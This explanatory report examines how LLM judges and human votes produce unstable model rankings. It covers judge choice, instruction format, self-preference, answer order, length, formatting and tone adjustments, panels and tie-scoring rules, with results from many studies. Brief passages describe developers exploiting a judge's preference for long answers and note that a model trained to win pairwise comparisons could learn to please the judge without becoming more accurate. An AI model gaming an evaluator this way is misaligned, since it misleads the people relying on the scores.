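Asking the judge for only a verdict raised ties from 18.5% of outcomes to 43.5% and lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score from 53.5 to 49.4. Extra ties pull a score towards 50, but this one fell below 50 because GPT-4.1 mini lost more wins than its opponent did. The missing explanation may not be the cause, because this setup also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and to correct mistakes.

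GPT-4.1 mini's win rate was between 53.0% and 53.9% in the four setups where the judge was asked for reasoning, and between 49.4% and 49.9% in the four where it was asked only for a verdict. So whether GPT-4.1 mini or o3-mini came out ahead depended on the output format, which a reader might not think to ask about. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

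One programming prompt shows how a changed verdict can be wrongly credited to new judge instructions. The prompt included three worked examples, so Yorke could test both answers by running them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three, yet in an earlier set of runs, in May, the default judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. The accuracy-first instructions reversed that verdict, but so did the default instructions when Yorke ran them again in August.

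Yagubyan found larger effects from rewording the judge's instructions. A version with the same meaning but a different structure changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. The test covered only ten questions, and each verdict was the majority of 20 repeats.

### Replacing the judge

In the May runs, Yorke also gave the default instructions to two other judges. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash moved GPT-4.1 mini's score by less than 0.2 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 35.0% of outcomes and lowered the score by 4 points. Each judge picked the opposite winner on about 8% of prompts, roughly four times as often as a repeat run of GPT-4.1 did. Yorke ran each judge only once, with somewhat different settings, so these results are less certain than the October ones.

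In Ayyagari's experiment, the judges produced similar rankings on AlpacaEval, with Kendall's tau between 0.87 and 0.96. On Arena-Hard, tau ranged from 0.42 to 0.87. At 0.42, two judges ordered about 13 of the 45 model pairs differently. A length limit had cut off some of the longer Arena-Hard answers, and judges may have differed in how harshly they marked those down.

Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings one might expect, such as a developer's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but only eight held in every run with every judge.

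These comparisons show that judges disagree, but not which judge is closer to human opinion. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this by having five model judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles that visitors had already voted on. The battles involved nine chat models from 2025, and each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. Han and Kim used Cohen's kappa to measure each judge's agreement with the voters on single battles, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They used Kendall's tau to compare each judge's ranking of the nine models with the voters' ranking.

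| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Pairs of models ordered differently from the voters (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

A random ranking would differ from the voters' on 18 pairs on average, so GPT-6 Luna barely did better than chance, possibly because Han and Kim ran it with its reasoning turned off. They had preregistered the prediction that rankings would change little with the judge, with a median tau above 0.8, but the median was 0.67. They ranked only nine models. Still, the two best judges were small, cheap models, and both agreed with voters more closely than the larger Claude models did.

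Collecting more verdicts didn't correct for a judge's disagreement with the voters. Han and Kim took 23 pairs of models for which the voters had a clear favourite, and measured how many verdicts it took to recover that favourite in 95% of random samples. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts per pair on 22 of the pairs. The human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs, because single votes are noisier. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, GPT-6 Luna failed to reach the 95% threshold on 16 pairs, Claude Opus 5.5 on eight and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on six.

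Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, concluded that the choice of model matters more than the other parts of a judge setup. They tested ten models with several versions of the instructions on two kinds of task. In one, the judges were given the correct answer and marked exam answers as right or wrong. Changing the model altered 4.1% of verdicts, compared with 2.5% for changing the level of detail in the instructions and 2.0% for changing how much the model reasoned. On the 47 most disputed answers, the figures were 36.5%, 17.5% and 13.5%.

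The results of the other task, in which the judges rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity, fit the conclusion less well. Changing the rating scale shifted the average rating by 0.13 points out of seven, slightly more than the 0.11 from changing the model. Most of this effect came from toxicity ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, where judges may have read zero as "neutral" when it was only the midpoint.

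Neither task involved choosing the better of two answers, so the conclusion may not carry over to win rates. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had no unchanged rerun for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 2.0% for reasoning was test–retest disagreement. In Yorke's pairwise comparison, asking the judge for only the verdict changed the outcomes about as much as replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini did, but it moved the score far more.

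### Do judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of related models, more than human voters do. It matters because a developer might be tempted to use its own model as the judge. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, linked self-preference to self-recognition. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from text by humans and other models, and that models fine-tuned to do this better also showed stronger self-preference.

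In a larger comparison published in September, *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, Arena (2026) reported that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer them. According to Han and Kim's account, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026, and most of the models favoured both their own answers and those of sibling models.

However, a gap between judges and voters can arise without bias. Suppose that in every battle 60% of visitors would prefer model A's answer. A judge that always picks the more popular answer will choose A every time, which is 67% more often than the voters do. If that judge is model A, it will seem to strongly favour its own answers when it is only less noisy than a single voter. Lower noise can't explain why a judge would favour a model that most voters dislike.

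In Han and Kim's results, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 both gave Google's models higher win rates than the voters did, by 15.5 and 12.6 points respectively. Self-preference could contribute to Gemini's gap but not to Claude's, and Claude marked down models from its own developer, Anthropic. Google's models were popular with the voters, and both judges were less noisy than the voters, so much of Gemini's gap may have nothing to do with who built it.

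This explanation fits the larger Claude judges less well. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth. But a judge can also favor another developer's models. GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI, raised the win rate of Anthropic's models by 24.5 points and slightly lowered that of OpenAI's.

A strong model may also favour its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on problems such as maths and coding, where a program or a known solution can show which answer is right. They concluded that stronger models preferred their own answers mainly because those answers were better. On such problems, self-preference does harm only when a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one.

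Most requests to chat models have no answer key, so it is harder to separate quality from bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, used trusted "gold" judgments to stand in for the true quality of each answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality, and found that stronger models often showed more self-preference. This is compatible with the maths and coding results. A strong model can be right to prefer its own answer when that answer is better and still lean towards itself when the two are equal. (Later checks with tighter controls have confirmed only some of the earlier findings.)

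A judge's self-preference matters most to a published win rate when the models are close. Yorke's comparison gives mixed evidence of this bias. GPT-4.1 was judging its smaller relative, GPT-4.1 mini, against another OpenAI model. Replacing the judge with Claude lowered GPT-4.1 mini's win rate by 4 points, which is consistent with self-preference, but replacing it with Gemini barely lowered the win rate.

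### Second opinions and panels

If no single judge is reliable, one remedy is to add a second from a different company. Han and Kim tested this with their three low-cost judges on the 23 pairs of models where the voters had a statistically significant preference. They counted how often a judge's verdicts also showed a significant preference, and how often that preference matched the voters'.

| Judges | Conclusions reached (of 23) | Matching the voters |
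|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring two judges to agree raised the average share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%. All of the gain came from removing GPT-6 Luna's mistakes, which left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion. Requiring Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to agree brought no improvement, because both made the same single mistake. Without human votes, an evaluator could not tell which of these situations applied.

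Larger panels work well when their members make different mistakes. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tasks, averaging three models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37%. Three judges with independent errors would reduce it by about 42%, so the errors overlapped only a little.

The overlap between judges seems to be larger in pairwise comparisons. Han and Kim found that in the 2,351 battles where all three low-cost judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78 with the voters' ranking, lower than either of the two best judges alone.

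A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of a panel. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, a panel of k judges is worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0.44, nine judges are worth two, and no number of additional judges would make the panel worth more than about 2.3. Han and Kim cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*, which found strongly correlated errors in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. There too, the best single judge did at least as well as the panel.

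Using a panel also gives a developer more combinations of judges to choose from. Five judges can form 26 panels of two or more, so a developer that picks the panel after seeing the verdicts has 26 chances to find a favourable result. Averaging protects against one judge's quirks only if the panel is chosen before anyone sees the verdicts.

### What a human vote can settle

Both the test of second opinions and the finding about shared errors treat the human vote as the right answer, which is a weak standard for a single battle. In Arena's study, as Han and Kim report it, the voter agreed with the judges in only 60.6% of the battles where all twelve had chosen the same response. The judges may share a bias, but they could also have picked the more popular response every time, if about 61% of visitors would have preferred it.

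The same doubt applies to the 15.8% of battles in which three judges all disagreed with the voter. Sensible judges will all disagree with a voter who makes an unusual choice. Han and Kim had only one vote per battle, so they couldn't separate bias shared by the judges from voter noise. Several votes on the same pair of answers would help, because opposing nine voters out of ten is stronger evidence of a judge's bias than opposing five.

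Averaging over many battles removes most of this noise. Across the 23 pairs of models with a clear favourite, the three low-cost judges shared only one wrong conclusion, which suggests that much of their disagreement with individual voters was noise. Enough votes can therefore show which of two models a particular crowd prefers, but not whether another crowd would agree. The votes Han and Kim used came from people on one website in 2025, and their sample left out tied battles.

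Votes also don't establish which answer is correct. A visitor who asks for a program may choose the better-presented one without running either. Han and Kim suggest, but did not test, that the larger Claude models may have agreed less with voters because they gave more weight to correctness and less to presentation. If so, the judge with the lower tau would be the better choice for a buyer who needs working code. In July 2026, Arena added a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as votes.

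When votes are the right standard, it doesn't take many to check a judge. In Han and Kim's data, 25 votes were enough to identify the crowd's favourite reliably for 15 of the 23 pairs with a clear gap, and 50 were enough for all but one. An evaluator could collect that many votes on a few pairs of models and choose the judge that agrees with them before running it on the comparison to be published.

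## How do answer order, length and formatting change verdicts, and do corrections work?

Two answers with the same content can look different to a judge because one comes first, and one may be longer, have more headings or sound more cheerful. Evaluators can balance out the effect of order because they decide where each answer appears. Length, formatting and tone are harder to correct for because they are part of the answers themselves, and a longer or better organised answer may really be better.

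### Early tests of answer order

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. They showed each pair to three judge models in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Claude v1 was also influenced by the label "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants reduced the share of pairs on which it favoured the first answer from 75.0% to 11.2%.

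Near-identical answers are a hard test for a judge, but order also mattered when the answers came from different models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 prompts with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% (66 of 80) when it came second. GPT-4 favored the first position instead, with Vicuna winning 51.3% when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. Both judges had instructions not to let the order affect them.

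Conflicts were rarer when one competitor was clearly better, as in Brocai and Becker's later tests. GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts on 4 of the 80 prompts when comparing Vicuna with the weaker Alpaca-13B, and on 37 when comparing Vicuna with ChatGPT.

### Order effects in current judges

A judge can change many verdicts when the answers swap places without favouring either position overall. Suppose a judge has to pick a winner, and it picks the first answer in both orders on a share F of the pairs and the second answer in both orders on a share S. Its flip rate, the share of pairs on which its preferred answer changes, is F + S. A model whose answer always comes first gains

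(F − S) ÷ 2

compared with its average over both orders. If F is 30% and S is 5%, the flip rate is 35% and the gain is 12.5 percentage points. If both are 17.5%, the flip rate is still 35%, but the gain is zero.

Current judges differ widely in position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench answers in March and April 2026. Position bias, measured as the distance from an even split between the two positions, ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4, for example, had a bias of 8.3 points.

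Norman and colleagues measured flip rates for 16 of the judges. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench.

Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the largest position bias, was also the most repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. A judge that always picks the first answer would score 1, the maximum, so rerunning a judge with the answers in the same order can't reveal position bias.

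Norman and colleagues turned off the judges' reasoning, which may have made the order effects larger. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models and longer reasoning greatly reduce such effects, but it tested the order of multiple-choice options and the position of information in a text, not pairs of answers to judge. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Miao and colleagues showed judges 1,850 pairs of answers in both orders. GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, was the most stable judge they tested. JEV, a much cheaper judge that returns probabilities and no text, changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 95 pairs, or 5.1%.

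Order seems to affect verdicts on summaries more. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to pick a winner from each of 1,200 pairs, and their flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a different collection of summaries, order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on 908 pairs. The model chose whichever summary came second on 794 of those pairs and whichever came first on only one.

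On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues had measured a bias of just 4.1 points for the same model. The direction of the bias can also change with the task. JEV was 6.4 points more accurate on JudgeBench when the better answer came second, but 2.8 points more accurate on another benchmark when the better answer came first. An evaluator therefore has to measure a judge's position bias on the prompts and answers it will judge.

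Published consistency rates are also hard to compare when judges can call ties, as *mimeo* (2026) points out. Suppose a judge gives verdicts at random. If it calls a tie 10% of the time and splits the rest evenly, its verdicts in the two orders will agree 42% of the time. If it calls a tie 80% of the time, they will agree 66% of the time.

### What to do with inconsistent pairs

The remedy that needs the fewest judgments is to judge each pair once, in a random order. Over many prompts, neither model gains from its position, although the order still affects individual verdicts and adds noise. Judging every pair in both orders removes that noise but doubles the number of judgments, and the evaluator then has to decide what to do when the two verdicts conflict.

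Suppose model A wins in both orders on 36 of 100 prompts, model B wins in both orders on 24, and the judge contradicts itself on the other 40. The evaluator could:

- count the 40 as ties, which gives A a win rate of 56%
- leave them out, which gives A 36 wins out of 60, or 60%
- average the strength of the two preferences and give the win to the model with the higher average

The result of averaging depends on how strong the preferences were. If, on 20 of the 40 prompts, the judge strongly prefers A in one order and only slightly prefers B in the other, and the preferences cancel out on the rest, A has 56 wins, 24 losses and 20 ties, for a win rate of 66%.

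MT-Bench counts a pair as a tie if the judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places. This never gives a model a win that depends on its position, but the judge's inconsistency still pulls the win rate towards 50%. Suppose model A wins three-quarters of the consistent pairs and a tie counts as half a win. A's win rate is then 72.5% if the judge contradicts itself on 10% of all pairs, but only 60% if it does so on 60% of them.

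Rates that high occurred in *WARP* (2026), a paper on modelling public opinion, where this rule produced ties on 46% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the settings.

Evidence is mixed on whether conflicting verdicts contain useful information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench. They picked the correct answer 60% to 69% of the time on pairs where swapping the order didn't change the verdict. On pairs where the verdict changed, the one from the original order was correct only 47% to 51% of the time, so an evaluator would lose little by calling those pairs ties.

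*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that judging each pair in both orders, and recording a tie when the verdicts conflicted, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 4.7 points. Some other judges had smaller gains that were not statistically significant. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, the same rule lowered every judge's accuracy by 3 to 13 points because it replaced some correct verdicts with ties. Some of that loss probably comes from the scoring, since replacing even random guesses with ties lowers accuracy if a tie earns no credit when one answer is correct.

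Wang and colleagues instead had people judge the prompts on which repeated verdicts varied most. With human decisions on 20% of the prompts, GPT-4's agreement with the majority of three annotators rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, compared with an average of 71.7% for the individual annotators. The cost for 80 prompts rose from about $6 to $23.

### Human voters and the left-hand answer

People can have position bias too. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. In May it added these votes to its leaderboards. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the new votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

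Arena corrected for the left-hand preference by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model for battles that began as direct chats:

P(left beats right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_left − s_right + d))

Here s is a model's strength and d is the advantage of being on the left, which Arena estimates from the votes. If d were 0.1, the left-hand model would win 52.5% of battles between two equally strong models. The changelog doesn't give the actual value of d. A second term adjusts for the company advantage in the same way.

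If the site puts models on the left and right at random, the left-hand preference should even out over many battles. The company advantage won't even out so easily, because a company whose models attract more direct chats will benefit more often.

### Adjusting for length

Zheng and colleagues tested whether padding could fool automatic judges. They took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 both preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. Automatic judges have also given high scores to answers with no real content.

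Ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, so Dubois and colleagues used a regression to separate the two in AlpacaEval. It predicts the probability that the judge prefers a model's answer to the baseline's:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(model term + length term + prompt term)

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into 50%. The model term is the difference in strength between the two models. The prompt term allows for the fact that some prompts suit the baseline better than others. The length term is

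φ × tanh((model's length − baseline's length) ÷ standard deviation of that difference)

where φ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so making an already long answer much longer has little further effect.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect the judge's existing verdicts on all 805 prompts.
2. Estimate how difficult each prompt is, using the verdicts on every model on the leaderboard.
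3. Estimate the other numbers, including φ, separately for each model, so that adding a new model doesn't change old scores.
4. Set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each prompt, and average the results.

The average is the length-controlled win rate. Suppose two models are equally strong, φ is 1, and one model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, which gives the longer answer a 68% chance of winning. Setting the length term to zero reduces that chance to 50%.

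To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked models either to be as concise as possible while still giving all necessary information, or to "answer with as much detail as possible". GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, so its standard answers scored 50% by definition.

| Model and requested length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
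| GPT-4 Turbo, standard | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, concise | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Claude 2.1, standard | 15.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude 2.1, detailed | 24.4% | 30.3% |

One sentence of instructions could move GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41.4 points, and the correction reduced that range to 9.7 points. Claude 2.1's detailed answers scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers before the correction, but more than 11 points lower after it. The remaining gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and standard answers could mean that the correction was incomplete or that the concise answers left out something useful.

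The correction also reordered the public leaderboard. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel gave answers almost twice as long as Claude 3 Opus's. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while Claude 3 Opus's rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. An older GPT-4 gained 20 places. The models that fell most were mostly open models trained on preference data, which fits Dubois and colleagues' suspicion that the developers of such models had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

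A developer could exploit a length correction by cutting its model's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the model's losses to its short answers and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this with GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

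They also compared their method with two others that had been proposed for AlpacaEval.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation with requested length | Points gained by cutting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Set the length term to zero | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Divide the win rate by a function of the length difference | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average the win rates for longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

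Dubois and colleagues' method did best on the first two measures, though the improvement in correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). But dividing by a function of length was harder to exploit. A researcher in 2024 could reasonably have chosen either correction, so researchers have to decide how to adjust for length as well as whether to do it.

### Adjusting for formatting

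In August 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators applied the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes style control, which adds four covariates (measured features whose effects a regression estimates) to the Bradley–Terry model:

- the length of the answer in tokens, the word fragments that language models process
- the number of headers
- the number of passages in bold
- the number of lists

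The probability that model A beats model B becomes

P(A beats B) = logistic(s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)

where s is a model's strength, each z compares the two answers on one feature, and each g measures how much that feature affects the votes. For length, the comparison starts from

(A's length − B's length) ÷ (A's length + B's length)

which measures the difference relative to the total. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS normalises these values so that the effects of different features are comparable, then fits all the strengths and style effects together. The style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

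Style control assumes that voters reward extra length equally, whichever model wrote the answer, whereas the AlpacaEval method estimates a separate length effect for each model.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Between equally strong models, one extra unit of normalised length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while one extra unit of lists raises it to only 50.8%.

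LMSYS also ranked models while controlling for length alone or formatting alone. The table gives some of these overall ranks, and several models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May version) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
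| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The first four models shared sixth place before the adjustment and were up to 14 places apart after it. Ranks also depended on which covariates LMSYS used. Claude 3 Opus was 14th with a control for length and 8th with a control for formatting. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose two places with one control and fell three with the other, but kept its original rank with both.

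Long answers tend to contain more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 because it then included part of the effect of length. The estimated effect of a covariate therefore depends on which other covariates are in the model.

By including or leaving out each of four covariates, an analyst can produce 16 versions of the leaderboard, and different ways of measuring the covariates would produce more. LMSYS published several versions along with its data and code, so readers could see how much the choice mattered. Readers can't see this when a developer's announcement quotes a single rank. GPT-4o mini ranked sixth or eleventh on the overall leaderboard depending on the version, so OpenAI could truthfully have quoted the higher rank and a competitor the lower one.

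The right adjustment may also differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena made the unadjusted Bradley–Terry ranking the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

### Adjusting for tone

In April 2025, after chat models had become more expressive, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the covariates. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the tone of each model's side of a conversation on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Its instructions were to ignore the user's messages and the subject matter, so a friendly explanation of a disease could still count as positive.

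Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking after this adjustment, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 63.7% of the time and negative ones 78.3% of the time. These raw win rates also reflect which models tended to write in each tone. In the regression, which accounts for the models' strengths, all the tone coefficients were below 0.05 in absolute value, compared with 0.238 for length. The number of emoji had almost no effect.

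Very negative answers beat negative ones 64.8% of the time and neutral ones 54.0% of the time. In LMArena's example of a very negative answer, a user asked when Egypt had been carried across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model replied that this was impossible and that the question was nonsense. If many answers with this label bluntly corrected a false assumption, voters may have rewarded them for being right.

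If so, the tone label partly measures accuracy. The label also comes from a language model following written instructions, so sentiment control reintroduces some of the choices researchers make when setting up a judge. A different labelling model, or a scale with three tones instead of five, could produce a different ranking.

### When a longer answer is a better one

Length has the same problem as tone, because longer answers are sometimes more helpful. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where showing the steps can make an answer both longer and better. The regression can't separate voters' preference for length from their preference for the steps, so the length coefficient includes the value of anything useful that tends to come with length.

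The possible error is large enough to matter on a close leaderboard. Suppose a model's answers average one normalised unit longer than its rivals'. With a coefficient of 0.249, style control lowers its rating by about 43 points relative to theirs. If half of that coefficient reflects explanations that users wanted, style control should not have removed about 22 of those points.

The raw and length-adjusted win rates also measure different things. A person choosing between two chat models will get each model's answers at their usual length, so the raw rate fits that choice. The adjusted rate is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a model wins because of its content, or who plans to specify the length of its answers. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the user wants to compare the models at equal length.

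Li, Miao and colleagues used RM-Bench to vary the style of answers while keeping their content fixed. The benchmark presents each right and wrong answer in three increasingly elaborate styles. When the two answers had the same style, GPT-6 picked the right one 91.8% of the time. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, its accuracy fell only to 90.1%, while JEV's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.6%.

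Norman and colleagues also found little sign of length bias. The correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges, though they tested only one set of instructions. A correlation this low can also occur when judges favor longer answers, if the longer answers in the sample are often worse.

These results suggest that some current judges need less correction than the GPT-4 Turbo judge used in AlpacaEval. When a judge is less influenced by length itself, more of any remaining link between length and winning probably comes from quality, so a length correction can do more harm. However, RM-Bench measures accuracy on pairs with a right answer, so GPT-6 may still favor elaborate writing when two answers are equally correct.

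### Rankings on questions with known answers

In *Correct Looks Better* (June 2026), Remeli and Hardt tested whether style changes whole rankings. They used five benchmarks with known answers, including school maths and graduate-level science questions, and had between 10 and 27 models answer in free text. A judge that couldn't see the correct answers compared the responses in pairs and chose the one it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt then compared the resulting Bradley–Terry ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

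With a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, as judge, the two rankings differed in the order of 6% to 9% of model pairs on four of the benchmarks, and 20% on the fifth, SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge. The judge itself answered only 4.9% of SimpleQA's questions correctly.

Remeli and Hardt next added Arena's four style covariates and a self-preference covariate marking answers from the judge's own model family. Correcting for style, self-preference or both barely changed the agreement with accuracy. This was surprising because in almost 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had little besides presentation to distinguish them.

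Those comparisons still contained useful information. A ranking based on them alone put about 16% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 10% when Remeli and Hardt used all the comparisons. One reason was that some models kept writing after their final answer, repeating it or inventing new questions. These models also tended to be less accurate, so a judge that penalised the repetition would usually favour the more accurate model.

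To check that the repetition itself affected the verdicts, Remeli and Hardt took 500 pairs in which neither response had this fault and added three copies of the question and answer to the end of one response. OpenAI's o3 chose the first response 65% of the time before the change, 29% when the copies were added to the first response, and 81% when they were added to the second. The repetition had no clear effect on 108 pairs where exactly one response was correct.

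Zheng and colleagues found the opposite in 2023: padding made an answer more attractive to two of their three judges. Their padding looked like extra points in a list, whereas text after a final answer looks like a malfunction. A length covariate counts both as extra words, even though judges may reward one and punish the other.

Remeli and Hardt's result is good evidence that style need not distort a ranking when the questions have correct answers and the models differ clearly in accuracy. They kept only models at least one percentage point apart in accuracy, although restoring the others on one benchmark made little difference. Some of the models were also very weak. The repetition fault appeared in 97.8% of the answers from one tiny Qwen model and in none of GPT-4o's, so the fault probably matters less among leading chat models.

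Style control may have moved some of Chatbot Arena's leading models so far because their scores are close and visitors often ask for things with no correct answer. Remeli and Hardt also did not test models that developers had trained to win pairwise comparisons. Such a model could learn whatever presentation the judge likes without becoming more accurate.

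## How do ties, scoring rules and error bars change a ranking?

Model A wins 40 of its 100 comparisons with model B, loses 30 and ties 30. Even if nobody disputes these verdicts, whoever reports them has to decide how to turn them into a score.

### One record, four scores

The table shows A's score under four scoring rules. The last column converts each score into a gap on Arena's rating scale. The last row assumes that the judge strongly preferred the winner in 5 of A's wins and 20 of its losses.

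| Rule | Calculation | A's score | A's rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the ties | 40 ÷ 70 | 57.1% | 50 points |
| Count a tie as half a win | 55 ÷ 100 | 55.0% | 35 points |
| Count only outright wins | 40 ÷ 100 | 40.0% | – |
| Count a tie as half a win and a strong preference as three wins | 65 ÷ 150 | 43.3% | −47 points |

The 40% in the third row is higher than B's 30% under the same rule, but anyone who takes 50% to mean an even match would read it as a defeat. A win rate of this kind means little without the opponent's win rate.

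In an early leaderboard update, Arena excluded ties and reported that Claude had won 32 of its 66 remaining battles with GPT-4, or 48%. If another 34 battles had ended in ties, Claude's win rate over all 100 would have been 49% counting each tie as half a win, and 32% counting each tie as zero.

Dropping ties and counting them as half a win always put the same model ahead in a direct contest, but they can rank two models differently when each has played a common baseline. If model C has 53 wins, 42 losses and 5 ties against B, it scores higher than A, by 55.5% to 55.0%, when ties count as half. With ties dropped, A leads by 57.1% to 55.8%, because dropping ties moves a score away from 50% and A has more of them.

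The rule in the last row comes from Arena-Hard, whose code counts each strong preference as three battles. A gets 35 + 5 × 3 = 50 wins, B gets 10 + 20 × 3 = 70, and the 30 ties are split equally. B now leads, although A won more battles.

Li and colleagues chose this rule because it penalises large losses more heavily, which helps to separate models. The rule is reasonable, since a useless answer does more harm than a slightly worse one. But the weight of three is a choice, and any weight above about 1.7 puts B ahead in this example. Yorke's scale, where a strong preference counts as twice a slight one, gives A a score of 48.8.

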